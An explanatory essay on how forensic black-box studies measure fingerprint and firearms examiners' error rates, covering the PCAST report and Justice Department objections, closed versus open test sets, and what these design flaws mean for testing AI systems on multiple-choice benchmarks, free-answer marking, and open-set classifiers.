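# Measuring AI error rates the way forensic examiners are tested, and which design flaws carry over

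## What a black-box study of forensic examiners measures

In a black-box study, forensic examiners judge many comparisons whose true answers the researchers know. The researchers count the wrong conclusions without considering how the examiners reached them. These examiners compare fingerprints, fired bullets, cartridge cases, shoe prints and similar marks, and tell investigators and courts whether a mark from a crime scene came from a particular person or object. Police have used fingerprints this way for more than a century, but nobody published a large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy until 2011.

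People who build AI systems test them in much the same way, by running them on inputs with known answers and counting the mistakes. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) traces the black-box idea to a 1963 paper by the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge, who described a system only by its inputs and outputs. It gives software validation as an everyday example, where the tester may know nothing about the code but knows what result to expect. Since 2011, statisticians and forensic practitioners have debated which features of such a test raise or lower its error rate. Anyone testing an AI system has to make choices about most of the same features.

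### How examiners compare and what they may conclude

An examiner starts with a questioned item, a trace of unknown origin. In fingerprint work this is a latent print, which someone left by accident on a surface such as a door handle or a plastic bag. It is often partial, smudged or distorted. The examiner compares it with a known, a reference print taken from an identified person with ink or a scanner. The known may come from a suspect or from a computer search that ranks the prints in a police database by similarity to the latent.

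The usual procedure has four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the latent print has enough detail to be worth comparing. If it doesn't, the examiner records "no value" and stops. Otherwise the examiner compares the two prints side by side and reaches one of three conclusions. An identification means that both prints came from the same source, an exclusion means that they did not, and "inconclusive" means that the examiner could not determine either. (Firearms examiners say "elimination" instead of exclusion, and some laboratories divide "inconclusive" into grades.) In verification, a second examiner checks the result. Many laboratories verify only identifications, and the second examiner often knows what the first one concluded.

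Examiners have no fixed rule for how much agreement is enough. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed these methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It quoted an expert group, which said that some fingerprint examiners want eight or twelve fairly rare features in common while others use no number, and that some exclude on a single unexplained difference that a colleague would tolerate. The firearms examiners' professional association lets its members identify a gun when two marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that the examiner thinks it practically impossible for another tool to have made the mark. PCAST called this definition circular.

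PCAST therefore classed these methods as subjective. The deciding step happens in the examiner's head, where nobody can inspect it, whereas each step of an objective method is specified exactly enough for a machine to carry out and a researcher to check. Researchers can test a subjective method only by its results, and they need results from outside real cases, where nobody knows the true answer. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one per 11 million cases. The figure came from dividing one known mistake by the 11 million identifications the bureau had made over 11 years, which assumes that every mistake had been discovered. One notorious error did come to light after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, when an FBI examiner matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". The Spanish authorities could not confirm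 the match, and Mayfield had nothing to do with the attack.

### Counting the errors

Once the researchers know the truth about every pair, each answer falls into one of six cells.

| True state | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source | a (correct) | b | c (false negative) |
| Different-source | d (false positive) | e | f (correct) |

The false positive rate is the share of different-source comparisons that examiners called identifications, d / (d + e + f). The false negative rate is the share of same-source comparisons that they called exclusions, c / (a + b + c). Both formulas include the inconclusive answers, b and e, in the denominator. Some analysts drop them and compute d / (d + f) and c / (a + c), so a rate means little unless its denominator is stated. How to score the inconclusive answers is also disputed. Luby and Kadane (2025) list at least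 two camps besides the studies that count every inconclusive as correct.

PCAST defined sensitivity as the share of same-source pairs that examiners identify, a / (a + b + c), and then mistakenly equated the remainder with the false negative rate. The two are equal only if no examiner answers "inconclusive".

An "error" in this count doesn't imply that the examiner did anything wrong. Two different fingers can leave marks that look alike by chance, and an examiner who follows every procedure may still call them a match. Other errors come from carelessness. Researchers can distinguish these causes when the method is objective, because they can check whether the prints met a written matching rule. A subjective method has no such rule to check, and its black-box error rate includes both kinds of error.

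The error count also comes from only a sample of comparisons. Suppose examiners make no false positives in 100 independent different-source comparisons. If the true rate were 3 percent, that result would still occur about one time in twenty, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. PCAST wanted juries to hear that 3 percent upper limit rather than the observed zero.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

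A black-box study pools many examiners' answers on many items to estimate how often examiners in a discipline make errors. A proficiency test, which laboratories repeat routinely, checks whether one examiner is competent. PCAST noted that proficiency tests are not meant to estimate a method's error rate. They may also be too easy for that purpose, since the president of the leading American supplier said publicly in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community".

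In a blind test, the laboratory mixes a made-up case into ordinary casework so that the examiner does not know it is a test. PCAST hoped to see blind tests in wide use within five years but thought it too early to require them. The National Institute of Justice uses "blind" in a different sense when it calls the 2011 fingerprint study double-blind. Participants in that study knew they were taking a test, but they did not know the true answers, and the researchers did not know whose answers they were reading.

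### The 2011 fingerprint study and its successor

The Madrid error prompted the FBI to commission research on fingerprint examination. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin, Buscaglia and colleagues, 2011) reports a study run by the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit. The researchers assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 same-source and 224 different-source, using 356 latents that 21 people had left. To make the different-source pairs hard, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for close non-matches, the prints most likely to fool an examiner in practice. Each of 169 practising examiners received about 100 pairs, on average 69 same-source and 33 different-source, and had several weeks to work through them on software that did not let them return to earlier pairs. The participants had a median of ten years' experience,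 83 percent held a professional certificate, and most were volunteers.

Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of different-source pairs where they had judged the latent good enough for an identification. That is 0.15 percent, which the paper rounds to 0.1. PCAST left out the 455 inconclusive answers and got 6 in 3,628, or 0.17 percent, with an upper limit of 0.33 percent. Five examiners made the six errors, and no two erred on the same comparison. Examiners also made 450 false negatives, or 7.5 percent of the same-source comparisons, inconclusives included. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one. In a background survey, 65 percent of participants had said they were unaware of ever having made such an error since their training, which is roughly what one would expect because examiners seldom learn the true answer.

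Error rates were low, but examiners differed widely in how often they reached a definite conclusion. On same-source pairs, the most cautious participant did so 15 percent of the time and the boldest 64 percent. Ulery and colleagues called averages over such a mixed population "of limited value". They had no list of American examiners from which to draw a representative sample, and they left out verification, which might have caught many of the errors.

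By 2022 the FBI had replaced its database search with a larger and better one, the Next Generation Identification system. A search that finds more similar prints from different people could, in principle, lead examiners to make more false identifications. Hicklin, Richetelli, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They assigned each of 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 300, 80 different-source and 20 same-source, and collected 14,224 responses. To and Cuellar (2026) describe the data in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The individual responses are public, with 2,830 on same-source pairs and 11,394 on different-source pairs. The examiners did not know the proportions of same-source and different-source pairs.

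On same-source pairs, 62.6 percent of responses were identifications, 4.2 percent exclusions, 17.5 percent inconclusive and 15.8 percent "no value". On different-source pairs, 0.2 percent were identifications, 69.8 percent exclusions, 12.9 percent inconclusive and 17.2 percent "no value". One participant made most of the false identifications. No two examiners made the same false identification, but 15 percent of the wrong exclusions were repeated. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the new search system had raised the false identification rate.

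Unlike the 2011 percentages, these include "no value" answers in the denominator. Excluding those answers gives a fairer comparison.

| Share of comparisons | 2011 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source: identification | about 61% | 74% |
| Same-source: inconclusive | about 31% | 21% |
| Same-source: exclusion (false negative) | 7.5% | 5% |
| Different-source: identification (false positive) | 0.15% | 0.2–0.3% |
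| Different-source: inconclusive | 11% | 16% |
| Different-source: exclusion | 89% | 84% |

The match is still imperfect, because the 2011 column also omits latents that the examiner thought good enough only for an exclusion. The 2011 examiners identified about 3,670 of some 6,000 same-source pairs, or 61 percent, and gave no definite answer on nearly a third. PCAST nevertheless gave their sensitivity as 92.5 percent, which is 100 minus their 7.5 percent false negative rate.

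The National Institute of Justice made a different mistake with the same figures. Its article explains the 0.1 percent as one wrong answer in every 1,000 identifications, and the 7.5 percent as nearly eight in every 100 exclusions. The study's rates are shares of the pairs shown, but the article treats them as shares of the answers given, d / (a + d) and c / (c + f). By the 2011 counts, about 1.6 in 1,000 identifications and 11 in 100 exclusions were wrong.

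The share of identifications or exclusions that are wrong depends on the mix of pairs the researchers chose. In the 2011 study, same-source pairs outnumbered different-source pairs by about three to two, while in the 2022 study four fifths of the pairs were different-source. Mostly because of this change in the mix, wrong identifications rose to roughly 1 percent of all identifications in 2022, several times the 2011 share, and wrong exclusions fell from 11 percent of all exclusions to about 1.5 percent. A juror who hears that an examiner has made an identification would like to know how often identifications are wrong, but nobody can work that out from a black-box study without also knowing what share of pairs in real casework are same-source.

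### Why PCAST insisted on such studies, and why the Justice Department objected

PCAST argued that a jury cannot interpret an examiner's report that two prints look alike without knowing how often prints from different people look alike to examiners. In an image PCAST borrowed from a 1991 court opinion, the matching pattern might be as common as a picture with two eyes or as unusual as the Mona Lisa. Research establishing that every fingerprint or shoe sole is unique does not show whether examiners can see the differences. Training, certificates and codes of ethics do not show this either, and PCAST pointed out that pseudoscience has them too. PCAST concluded that a subjective method is valid only if several independent black-box studies have measured its error rate and found it acceptable.

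The PCAST report set six conditions for a study to count as evidence that a forensic method is valid. The study must include enough examiners and enough items like those in real casework. Nobody in contact with the examiners may know the answers, and the researchers must fix their analysis in advance. Those running the study must have no stake in the outcome, the data must be open, and separate groups must reach similar results. At the time, fingerprint examination had two suitable studies. PCAST judged bitemark analysis to be far from valid.

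The US Department of Justice, which employs many forensic examiners and uses their evidence in prosecutions, replied in a 2021 statement. It first objected to PCAST's claim that pattern comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The international vocabulary of metrology, which PCAST itself relied on, reserves "measurement" for properties that have a magnitude. By that definition, the Department argued, examiners don't measure anything, because they look at features and report in words. The Department found none of the six conditions strange on its own, but said that no authority requires all six. The international standard for testing laboratories requires only enough validation for the intended use. A review of fingerprint research by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had also used studies of every design, on the ground that imperfect studies can support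 one another.

The Department's third objection was that an error rate from a study can't simply be applied to another laboratory, examiner or case. The rate depends on who took part, how hard the items were and what instructions the participants had. The examiners also knew they were being tested and worked without a second examiner to check them. The Department said that a court needs to know the risk of error in the case before it, and that the best protection for a wrongly accused person is to have the evidence examined again.

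Much of this third objection is sound, and PCAST's own evidence supports it. The second fingerprint study that PCAST accepted, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons. That is 4.2 percent, about 25 times the FBI figure calculated the same way, although 35 of the 42 may have been clerical errors. The two figures cannot both be the error rate of fingerprint examination. But PCAST recommended giving jurors both studies' results rather than a single number, telling them that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI study and 1 in 18 based on the Miami-Dade study. It also wanted examiners to show that the items in a study resembled those in the case.

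The Department is less convincing when it denies that error rates have to come from tests of this kind. The alternatives it names are competency tests, proficiency tests and studies of other designs, and any of these that yield an error rate also do so by comparing conclusions with known answers. The dispute over metrology seems to matter less than either side supposed. A conclusion of "identification" has no magnitude, but it can be false, and one can count how often it is. The Department accepted that every method has an error rate above zero and that black-box studies yield valuable information. The two sides still disagree about which designs to trust and how widely their results apply.

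### The same test with an AI system in the examiner's place

Both questions also apply to AI. A filter that sorts email and a language model that marks exam answers against a reference answer each assign an item one of a few conclusions, using a process that users cannot readily inspect. Their results can be sorted into the six cells above. If a "spam" label is treated as an identification, a legitimate message in the spam folder is a false positive. For the marking model, a false positive is a wrong answer marked correct. Some AI tests allow the system to abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, which corresponds to an inconclusive. Others force a choice, which leaves the middle column empty.

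Known true answers are the part of a black-box study that carries over least well to AI tests. Fingerprint researchers know which finger made each print because they collected the prints under controlled conditions. The right label for an email or an essay often depends on another person's judgement, so some of the "errors" in an AI test may be mistakes in the answer key.

| Forensic black-box study | AI classification test | AI judging test |
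|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Model, with its instructions and settings | Model acting as marker |
| Questioned item | Email to sort | Exam answer to mark |
| Known | Definition or labelled examples of spam | Reference answer or marking guide |
| Identification / inconclusive / exclusion | Spam / abstention / not spam | Correct / abstention / incorrect |
| True answer, known from how the prints were collected | Label, usually from human annotators | Mark given by an expert or an answer key |

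## Tests in which the right answer is always among the options

The fingerprint studies of 2011 and 2022 showed examiners one pair of prints at a time, and in many pairs the two prints came from different people. For many years, firearms researchers instead mailed each examiner questioned bullets along with test-fired bullets from a handful of guns, and asked which gun had fired each questioned bullet. In most of these studies, every questioned bullet came from one of those guns, a design called a closed set. In an open set, the right gun may be missing, and the examiner has to notice when it is.

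Examiners hardly ever fail closed-set tests. The longest-running one, known as the 10-barrel test, began in the 1990s and asks them to assign 15 questioned bullets to ten pistol barrels. Hamby, Brundage and colleagues reported in *A Worldwide Study of Bullets Fired From 10 Consecutively Rifled 9MM RUGER* (2018) that 697 examiners from 32 countries had taken it. They called eight of about 10,450 bullets inconclusive and assigned none to the wrong barrel. Operators of several computerised imaging systems also took the test and got everything right. In 2009 the chief of the FBI's firearms unit, citing studies with virtually no errors, wrote that a qualified examiner "will rarely if ever commit a false-positive error".

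PCAST thought the test design explained much of this success. It accepted only one firearms study, an open one, as properly designed. Several courts have since cited PCAST's report when limiting what firearms examiners may tell a jury, and the Department of Justice complained about this in its 2021 statement.

Firearms examiners mostly compare scratches. A gun barrel has spiral grooves, and the tool that cuts them leaves tiny imperfections that mark each bullet on its way out. Other parts of the gun mark the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the powder. Examiners first check class characteristics, which are features set by the gun's design, such as calibre, and eliminate the gun if these differ. Otherwise they compare the finer marks under a microscope. Guns made one after another with the same tool are the hardest to tell apart, because some marks can carry over from one to the next.

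### How a set gives answers away

In a closed-set test, an examiner who matches each bullet to the most similar known sample will be right whenever the sample from the true gun looks most similar. The examiner never has to decide whether the two are similar enough to have come from the same gun. That decision is often the hard part of casework, because the marks from a suspect's gun will resemble those on the crime-scene bullet to some degree whether or not the gun fired it.

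Examiners can work out that the set is closed without being told. The Miami-Dade police ran one such study with ten pistol slides (the slide is the moving upper part of a pistol) and didn't say whether every cartridge case had a match. They conceded that participants could have guessed from the answer sheet that every case did. PCAST added that examiners become more confident in this guess as they work, because they find a close match for one case after another.

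Some studies drop the knowns and ask the examiner to sort one pile of items by gun. Researchers liked this within-set design because a small pile yields many comparisons. Ten cartridge cases, for example, make 45 pairs. But the 45 answers depend on one another. If A and B came from the same gun, then C matches both or neither, so comparing C with A also settles whether C matches B. Three items allow eight patterns of match and non-match across their three pairs, but only five are consistent. Ten items allow about 35 trillion patterns, of which 115,975 are consistent. An examiner who is unsure about one pair can often work it out from the others. Jeff Salyards, director of the US military's Defense Forensic Science Center, told PCAST that it was like solving a Sudoku puzzle.

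PCAST reviewed two within-set FBI studies in which examiners found 55 of 61 matches and made no false positives. The lack of false positives is hard to interpret without knowing how many definite answers the examiners gave. In one study, they made 704 different-source comparisons and called 97 percent of them inconclusive, leaving 18 definite answers. Even if those answers were independent, zero errors in 18 is compatible with a true error rate of 15 percent. The other study had 333 different-source comparisons and did not report how many were inconclusive.

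The same kind of deduction can help when the test includes known samples. If an examiner assumes that every gun in the packet fired at least one of the questioned bullets, a gun with no matched bullet near the end of the test is a likely source of those that remain.

### A rule that never answers "none of these"

Suppose an examiner or a computer program always names the closest known sample, and that this is the right one 95 percent of the time when the true source is present. On a closed set, where the true source is always present, this rule scores 95 percent.

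Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the true source is missing from the options for 200 of them. On the 800 items where it is present, the rule gets 760 right and 40 wrong. On the other 200, the rule still names a source every time, so it is always wrong. Its score falls to 76 percent, and 200 of its 240 errors could not occur in a closed set, where the true source is always among the options.

More generally, let *p* be the share of items whose source is absent, *a* the accuracy when the source is present, and *r* the share of source-absent items on which the examiner correctly names no source. The overall score is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pr*. In a closed set, *p* is zero and the score is simply *a*, so a test taker who would always name a source when the true one is absent loses no points.

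This can rank test takers in the wrong order. A more careful rule might name the closest known only if it is close enough. It would get 90 percent of the source-present items right, because it misses some true matches, but it would correctly reject 95 percent of the source-absent ones.

| Rule | Closed set | Source absent for one fifth of items | Source-absent items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the closest known | 95% | 76% | 0% |
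| Names the closest known only if close enough | 90% | 91% | 95% |

With these numbers, the careful rule is better when the source is absent for more than 5 percent of items, but it would still score lower on a closed-set test. A laboratory that chose staff or software by closed-set scores would therefore favor those that name someone more readily.

Real examiners don't follow the reckless rule. They can answer "inconclusive" or "elimination", and one has to measure how often they do so when the source is absent.

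### Two studies that left the right gun out

The Miami-Dade police did this in part. Fadul, Hernandez and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study to Improve the Scientific Foundation*, used ten Glock barrels that the factory had made one after another. Each of 165 examiners received ten questioned bullets and pairs of test-fired bullets from barrels 1 to 8. Eight of the questioned bullets came from those barrels. The other two, labelled G and J, came from barrel 9, for which the examiners had no knowns. Barrel 4, meanwhile, had knowns but no questioned bullets. PCAST called this design "partly open". (It also described the packets wrongly, as 15 questioned samples from ten pistols.)

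The same police department also ran the fingerprint study whose error rate was much higher than the FBI's, and people confuse it with the firearms study. *PCAST's Review of Firearms Identification as Reported in the Press* (2017), a blog post written to correct a newspaper's account of the firearms figures, presented the fingerprint result as one of those figures.

The study that PCAST accepted was *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014), from the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. The Defense Forensic Science Center, which was dissatisfied with set-based studies, helped pay for it. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets, each containing one questioned cartridge case and three knowns from a single gun. That gun had fired the questioned case in five of the sets but not in the other ten.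 The researchers used three knowns because some laboratories do not allow one-to-one comparisons. This also let them measure how often a gun fails to leave usable marks, which happened for 2.3 percent of the knowns.

All the cartridge cases came from 25 new Ruger SR9 pistols, and no pistol appeared in more than one set of the same packet. The researchers divided the pistols into five groups of five, A to E. An examiner in group A compared cartridge cases from each A pistol with others from the same pistol, cases from the five B pistols with cases from the five D pistols, and cases from the five C pistols with cases from the five E pistols, so each pistol appeared in only one set. Examiners had warned the researchers at the design stage that they remember patterns from one comparison to the next, but remembering a pattern doesn't help when no pistol is repeated.

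*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns a larger follow-up, explains the two terms usually used for this design. It is "open" because some cartridge cases have no partner from the same gun, and "independent" because the examiner works through separate small sets. One remaining weakness was that every packet had five same-source and ten different-source sets, so an examiner who learned the split from a colleague could have used it to help work out the answers. PCAST would have varied the proportion from one examiner to the next. The researchers instead kept the split secret and asked participants not to discuss their packets.

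### Is the gap really a hundredfold?

PCAST put the three kinds of study side by side.

| Design | Correct or excluded | Inconclusive | False positive | Inconclusive, share of all answers | False positives, share of conclusive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (four studies) | 10,205 | 23 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Partly open (Miami-Dade) | 188 | 138 | 4 | 41.8% | 2.1% |
| Open (Ames Laboratory) | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 33.7% | 1.5% |

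PCAST concluded from this that closed sets make examiners seem far more accurate than they are. PCAST (2017) repeated in an addendum that closed-set studies had underestimated the false positive and inconclusive rates "by more than 100-fold".

Taken at face value, the table roughly supports a hundredfold difference. Inconclusive answers were about 190 times as common in the Miami-Dade study as in the closed sets, and 150 times as common in the Ames study. False positives were 106 times as common in the Miami-Dade study and 78 times as common in the Ames study. However, the closed-set false positive rate is based on only two errors. If the true rate were 0.06 percent, the upper limit PCAST calculated, the Ames rate would be only about 25 times as high.

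A bigger problem is that the numbers in the first column count different things. The 188 and the 1,421 are counts of source-absent items for which examiners correctly named no source. The 10,205 is a count of bullets and cartridge cases that examiners assigned to the right gun. PCAST was therefore comparing how often examiners name a wrong gun when the right one is missing with how often they do so when it is present.

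Firearms examiners seem to have been the first to object to this in print. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee, a group of sixteen practitioners and four outside specialists who help write standards for American forensic laboratories, published its *Response to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* in 2016. The subcommittee pointed out that PCAST had counted correct identifications where it should have counted correct exclusions, and that the results "are not false positive error rates and should not be reported as such". It also found that PCAST had given one study 300 answers when it had 450, counted that study's 30 examiners again in a later total, and left out the second phase of the pistol-slide study, which had one more false positive. Correcting these counts gives three wrong assignments in about 11,500 answers, which barely changes the rate.

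A closed-set test does include different-source comparisons, because an examiner who assigns a bullet to barrel 3 also implicitly rules out the nine other barrels. But a single good match to barrel 3 settles all nine exclusions, so they don't show what the examiner would have done if barrel 3 had not been among the options.

The published counts allow a fairer comparison because the Miami-Dade and Ames studies also included source-present items. The error rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers, including inconclusives.

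| Study | True source | Answers | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed sets | present | 10,230 | 2 (0.02%) | 23 (0.2%) |
| Miami-Dade | present | 1,320 | 8 (0.6%) | 4 (0.3%) |
| Ames Laboratory | present | 1,090 | 4 (0.4%) | 11 (1.0%) |
| Miami-Dade | absent | 330 | 4 (1.2%) | 138 (41.8%) |
| Ames Laboratory | absent | 2,178 | 22 (1.0%) | 735 (33.7%) |

The inconclusive column is striking. When the source was present, examiners were almost never inconclusive, whichever design they faced. When it was absent, they were inconclusive between a third and two fifths of the time. In the Miami-Dade study the same people looked at bullets from the same batch of barrels, and inconclusive answers were still nearly 140 times as common for G and J as for the other eight bullets. So the hundredfold gap in inconclusives is real, but it doesn't show that examiners in closed sets were exploiting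 hints. Closed sets simply leave out the items on which examiners hesitate. (A few of the 138 answers are also a matter of coding. Seven examiners circled "elimination" for G and J but did not link the two bullets to each other, and Fadul and colleagues recorded their 14 answers as inconclusive.)

The reasons for the difference in wrong answers are less clear. Within the Miami-Dade study, the error rate among conclusive answers was 0.6 percent with the source present and 2.1 percent with it absent, a factor of about 3.4. The source-present rate was itself 31 times the rate in the closed sets. Part of that gap may come from the design, since an examiner who thinks that every bullet has a match in the set can use that to choose an answer. Part of it surely comes from the guns. Most of the closed-set answers concern Ruger barrels, while the Miami-Dade study used Glock barrels with polygonal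 rifling, which New York police had found in 1996 to mark bullets poorly, although these barrels also had an added pattern meant to help with identification. The examiners differed as well, and nobody has tried to separate these causes by giving similar examiners the same guns in closed and open packets.

The factor of 3.4 is also uncertain, because all four false positives on G and J came from two examiners, and seven examiners made the eight errors on the other bullets. Fadul and colleagues also don't report how many of those eight errors were matches to the wrong barrel and how many were wrong eliminations.

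The two examiners both assigned G and J to barrel 4, the only barrel whose test-fired bullets had no questioned bullet to go with them. The marks may have looked alike. But an examiner would also have put the two leftover bullets there if they believed that every questioned bullet came from one of the barrels and that each barrel had fired at least one of them.

"More than 100-fold" is therefore a poor estimate of how far closed sets distort the false positive rate. A closed set has no source-absent items, so it can't be used to estimate how often examiners name a gun when the right one is missing. That seems a more damaging objection than PCAST's. It also applies to Hamby and colleagues, who used a statistical model to put the average error rate at 0.053 percent and described it as the chance of calling a match where there is none. Their model allows for one answer influencing another, but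 no model can make up for the lack of source-absent items.

### The examiners' defence of closed sets

Despite its own point about closed sets, the subcommittee argued that they are hard tests and that low error rates on them count in the discipline's favour. Three of the four closed-set studies used consecutively made barrels or slides, which examiners rarely see in real cases. The researchers chose them as a worst case because they wanted different guns whose marks looked as alike as possible. The fourth study used pistols of one model with known carry-over marks on one of their parts.

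This is good evidence that the tests weren't trivial. Assigning 15 bullets to ten near-identical barrels without a mistake takes skill, and the 10-barrel test is decent evidence that consecutively made barrels leave distinguishable marks. But this difficulty bears only on whether the closest known sample is the right one, not on what happens when the right one is missing. Consecutive barrels would have been ideal for finding that out, because the barrel made just before or after the true one is the most tempting wrong answer. The Miami-Dade researchers used them this way for two bullets out of ten.

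The subcommittee also rejected the Sudoku comparison because, with 15 questioned items and only ten knowns, an examiner can't pair them off one to one and deduce the rest. That is true, and it weakens the deduction considerably. An examiner who has placed 14 bullets can infer the last one only if some barrel is still unmatched, and only by assuming that every barrel fired at least one of the bullets. But an examiner can still follow the rule of picking the closest known when the numbers are unequal.

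The subcommittee's third argument was about realism. A firearms examiner typically opens a package with dozens of items from one scene and works out which belong together. The subcommittee wrote that fifteen isolated comparisons may suit a statistician but do not resemble that job. PCAST answered that what matters in court is whether an examiner can link ammunition to one particular gun, which is a different skill from sorting a pile. Each side is right about part of the work. Examiners do sort items in casework, and they can reason from one item to another there just as they can in the test. But the conclusion a jury hears is usually about the defendant's gun, and a crime-scene bullet may well have come from a gun that nobody has recovered.

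At least two researchers who worked on set-based studies partly accepted the criticism. Stephen Bunch, who had co-authored one with eight FBI examiners, agreed that such designs are problematic but thought that a proper analysis could rescue some of them. He estimated how many of his comparisons were independent and calculated an upper limit of 4.3 percent for the false positive rate, about twice the Ames figure of 2.2 percent. Another researcher, who wrote the closed-set study with three pistols, said that supplying known samples for only some of the guns would better reflect real evidence, even if it led to more inconclusive answers.

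An open design is not enough to make a study's error rate apply to a whole discipline. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) says that since PCAST's report, many researchers have treated such features as a checklist and assumed that a study with all of them yields a discipline-wide error rate. The Ames rate of about 1 percent is an average that hides large differences between examiners, since five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false positives. Scoring the 735 inconclusive answers differently would also change the rate a good deal.

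### Multiple-choice questions as closed sets

Much of the testing of language models uses closed sets, and here the full set of options is visible to the test taker. Each question in a multiple-choice benchmark has a short list of options, exactly one of which is right. Well-known examples are MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects with four options per question; MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, with up to ten; and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

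The list of options can help a model in the ways a packet of known samples helps an examiner. The model only needs to find the option that looks most like a right answer, and if it rules out three of four, the fourth must be right. It normally can't use one question to deduce the answer to another, because testers put each question to it separately.

Unlike bullets, answer options can also give away which of them is right, even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on new lists of options.

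| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (an expansion of GPQA) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

A model that sees only the answer options, without the question, does better than guessing because right and wrong options differ in ways unrelated to the question. For instance, one option may be the odd one out. Using language models to write the wrong options may make this worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to lengthen the lists from four options to ten. Although more options make a correct guess less likely, the advantage over guessing grew from 14 points to 31.

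Attempts to fix these tests have not gone well. After critics found that models could spot the odd one out in TruthfulQA, its makers cut the options to one right and one wrong answer. Qwen3-4B's score of 83 percent was on this version. Other researchers published a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, to reduce such problems, but the trained model scored higher from the options alone on the cleaned-up version (93 percent) than on the original (87 percent).

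These figures measure how much the options reveal about the answer, but a model that also sees the question may not use that information. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Still, the effect on a score could be large. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest from the options, with success rate *g*. Its score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. If it scores 60 percent on a ten-option test and *g* is the nominal 10 percent, it knows about 56 percent of the answers. If *g* is 41 percent, it knows about 32 percent. The true share for any given model is presumably between these two figures, but it can't be determined from the score alone.

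### Taking the options away

An alternative is to ask the question without the options. This used to be impractical because people can phrase a right answer in many ways, which makes marking difficult. Chandak and colleagues used a second language model to compare each free answer with the reference answer, which they call answer matching. When they checked the method against human markers, recent models' marks agreed with the humans' about as well as the humans' marks agreed with each other.

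On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 percent across the models tested, and the best of these mid-2025 models scored 60 percent. Some models that did well at multiple choice dropped several places in the ranking on free answers, while several of OpenAI's smaller models rose. The comparison covers only questions that have a single answer and make sense without the options. Filtering for these removed more than half of the questions and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions.

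Chandak and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same hard mathematics problems in several formats, including free answers that software can check automatically. They measured how well the results from each format agreed, problem by problem, with the free-answer results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. Multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option on a problem it could not solve without the options.

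Models also used the list of options to check their work. They typically solved the problem first and then looked for their answer in the list. If it wasn't there, it had to be wrong, so they tried again or went through the options one by one. An examiner in a closed set can catch an error the same way when a bullet seems to match none of the knowns. A chatbot answering an open question has no list to check its answer against.

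### Adding "none of the above"

The Ames researchers gave examiners a known sample to compare against, but it was often the wrong one. The closest equivalent for a language model is a multiple-choice question with the right option deleted and "none of the above" offered as an answer. Removing all the options is not quite equivalent, because the examiners still had a known sample.

According to Chandak and colleagues, adding "none of the above" in effect makes the model judge every option separately. They tested a strict version of that task on the mathematics problems, showing the model one option at a time and giving it credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. The model scored about 50 percent overall, very near the 52 percent for free answers. Yet problem-by-problem agreement was only 0.43, better than ordinary multiple choice but far below the 0.97 or more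 that answer matching achieved. The total was about right even though the model often got credit for the wrong problems. The format might therefore be good enough for estimating a single error rate, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which problems the model can solve.

The forensic studies suggest that "none of the above" should be the right answer to some questions. Otherwise the set is still closed, and a model can learn to ignore the option. It also should not be right at a fixed, guessable rate, for the reason PCAST gave about the Ames packets. The score on questions where "none of the above" is right needs its own row, as in the table of source-present and source-absent items above, because a combined score can hide the errors of a model that always picks one of the other options.

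### Fixed labels, face searches and two-way contests

The same arithmetic applies to any system that has to choose from a list. A program that sorts bird photographs into ten species usually divides 100 percent of its confidence among the ten names. When shown an eleventh species, it will still name one of the ten. If the test photographs contain only those ten species, the program's accuracy is the *a* of the formula, and the test doesn't measure *r*. A tester can find *r* by adding photographs of other birds and of other animals, such as squirrels, and letting the program answer "unknown" when its confidence is low.

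A face-search program ranks the people in a database by similarity to a photograph, much as police fingerprint searches rank prints, so someone always comes first. In a closed test, every photograph shows a person in the database, and the tester counts how often that person comes first. An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect can't assume the suspect is in the database, so an open test also includes people who aren't, and the tester counts how often the program returns a candidate anyway. The operator can reduce these false alarms by requiring a higher similarity, but the program then misses more people who are in the database, and the figure from a closed test measures neither effect.

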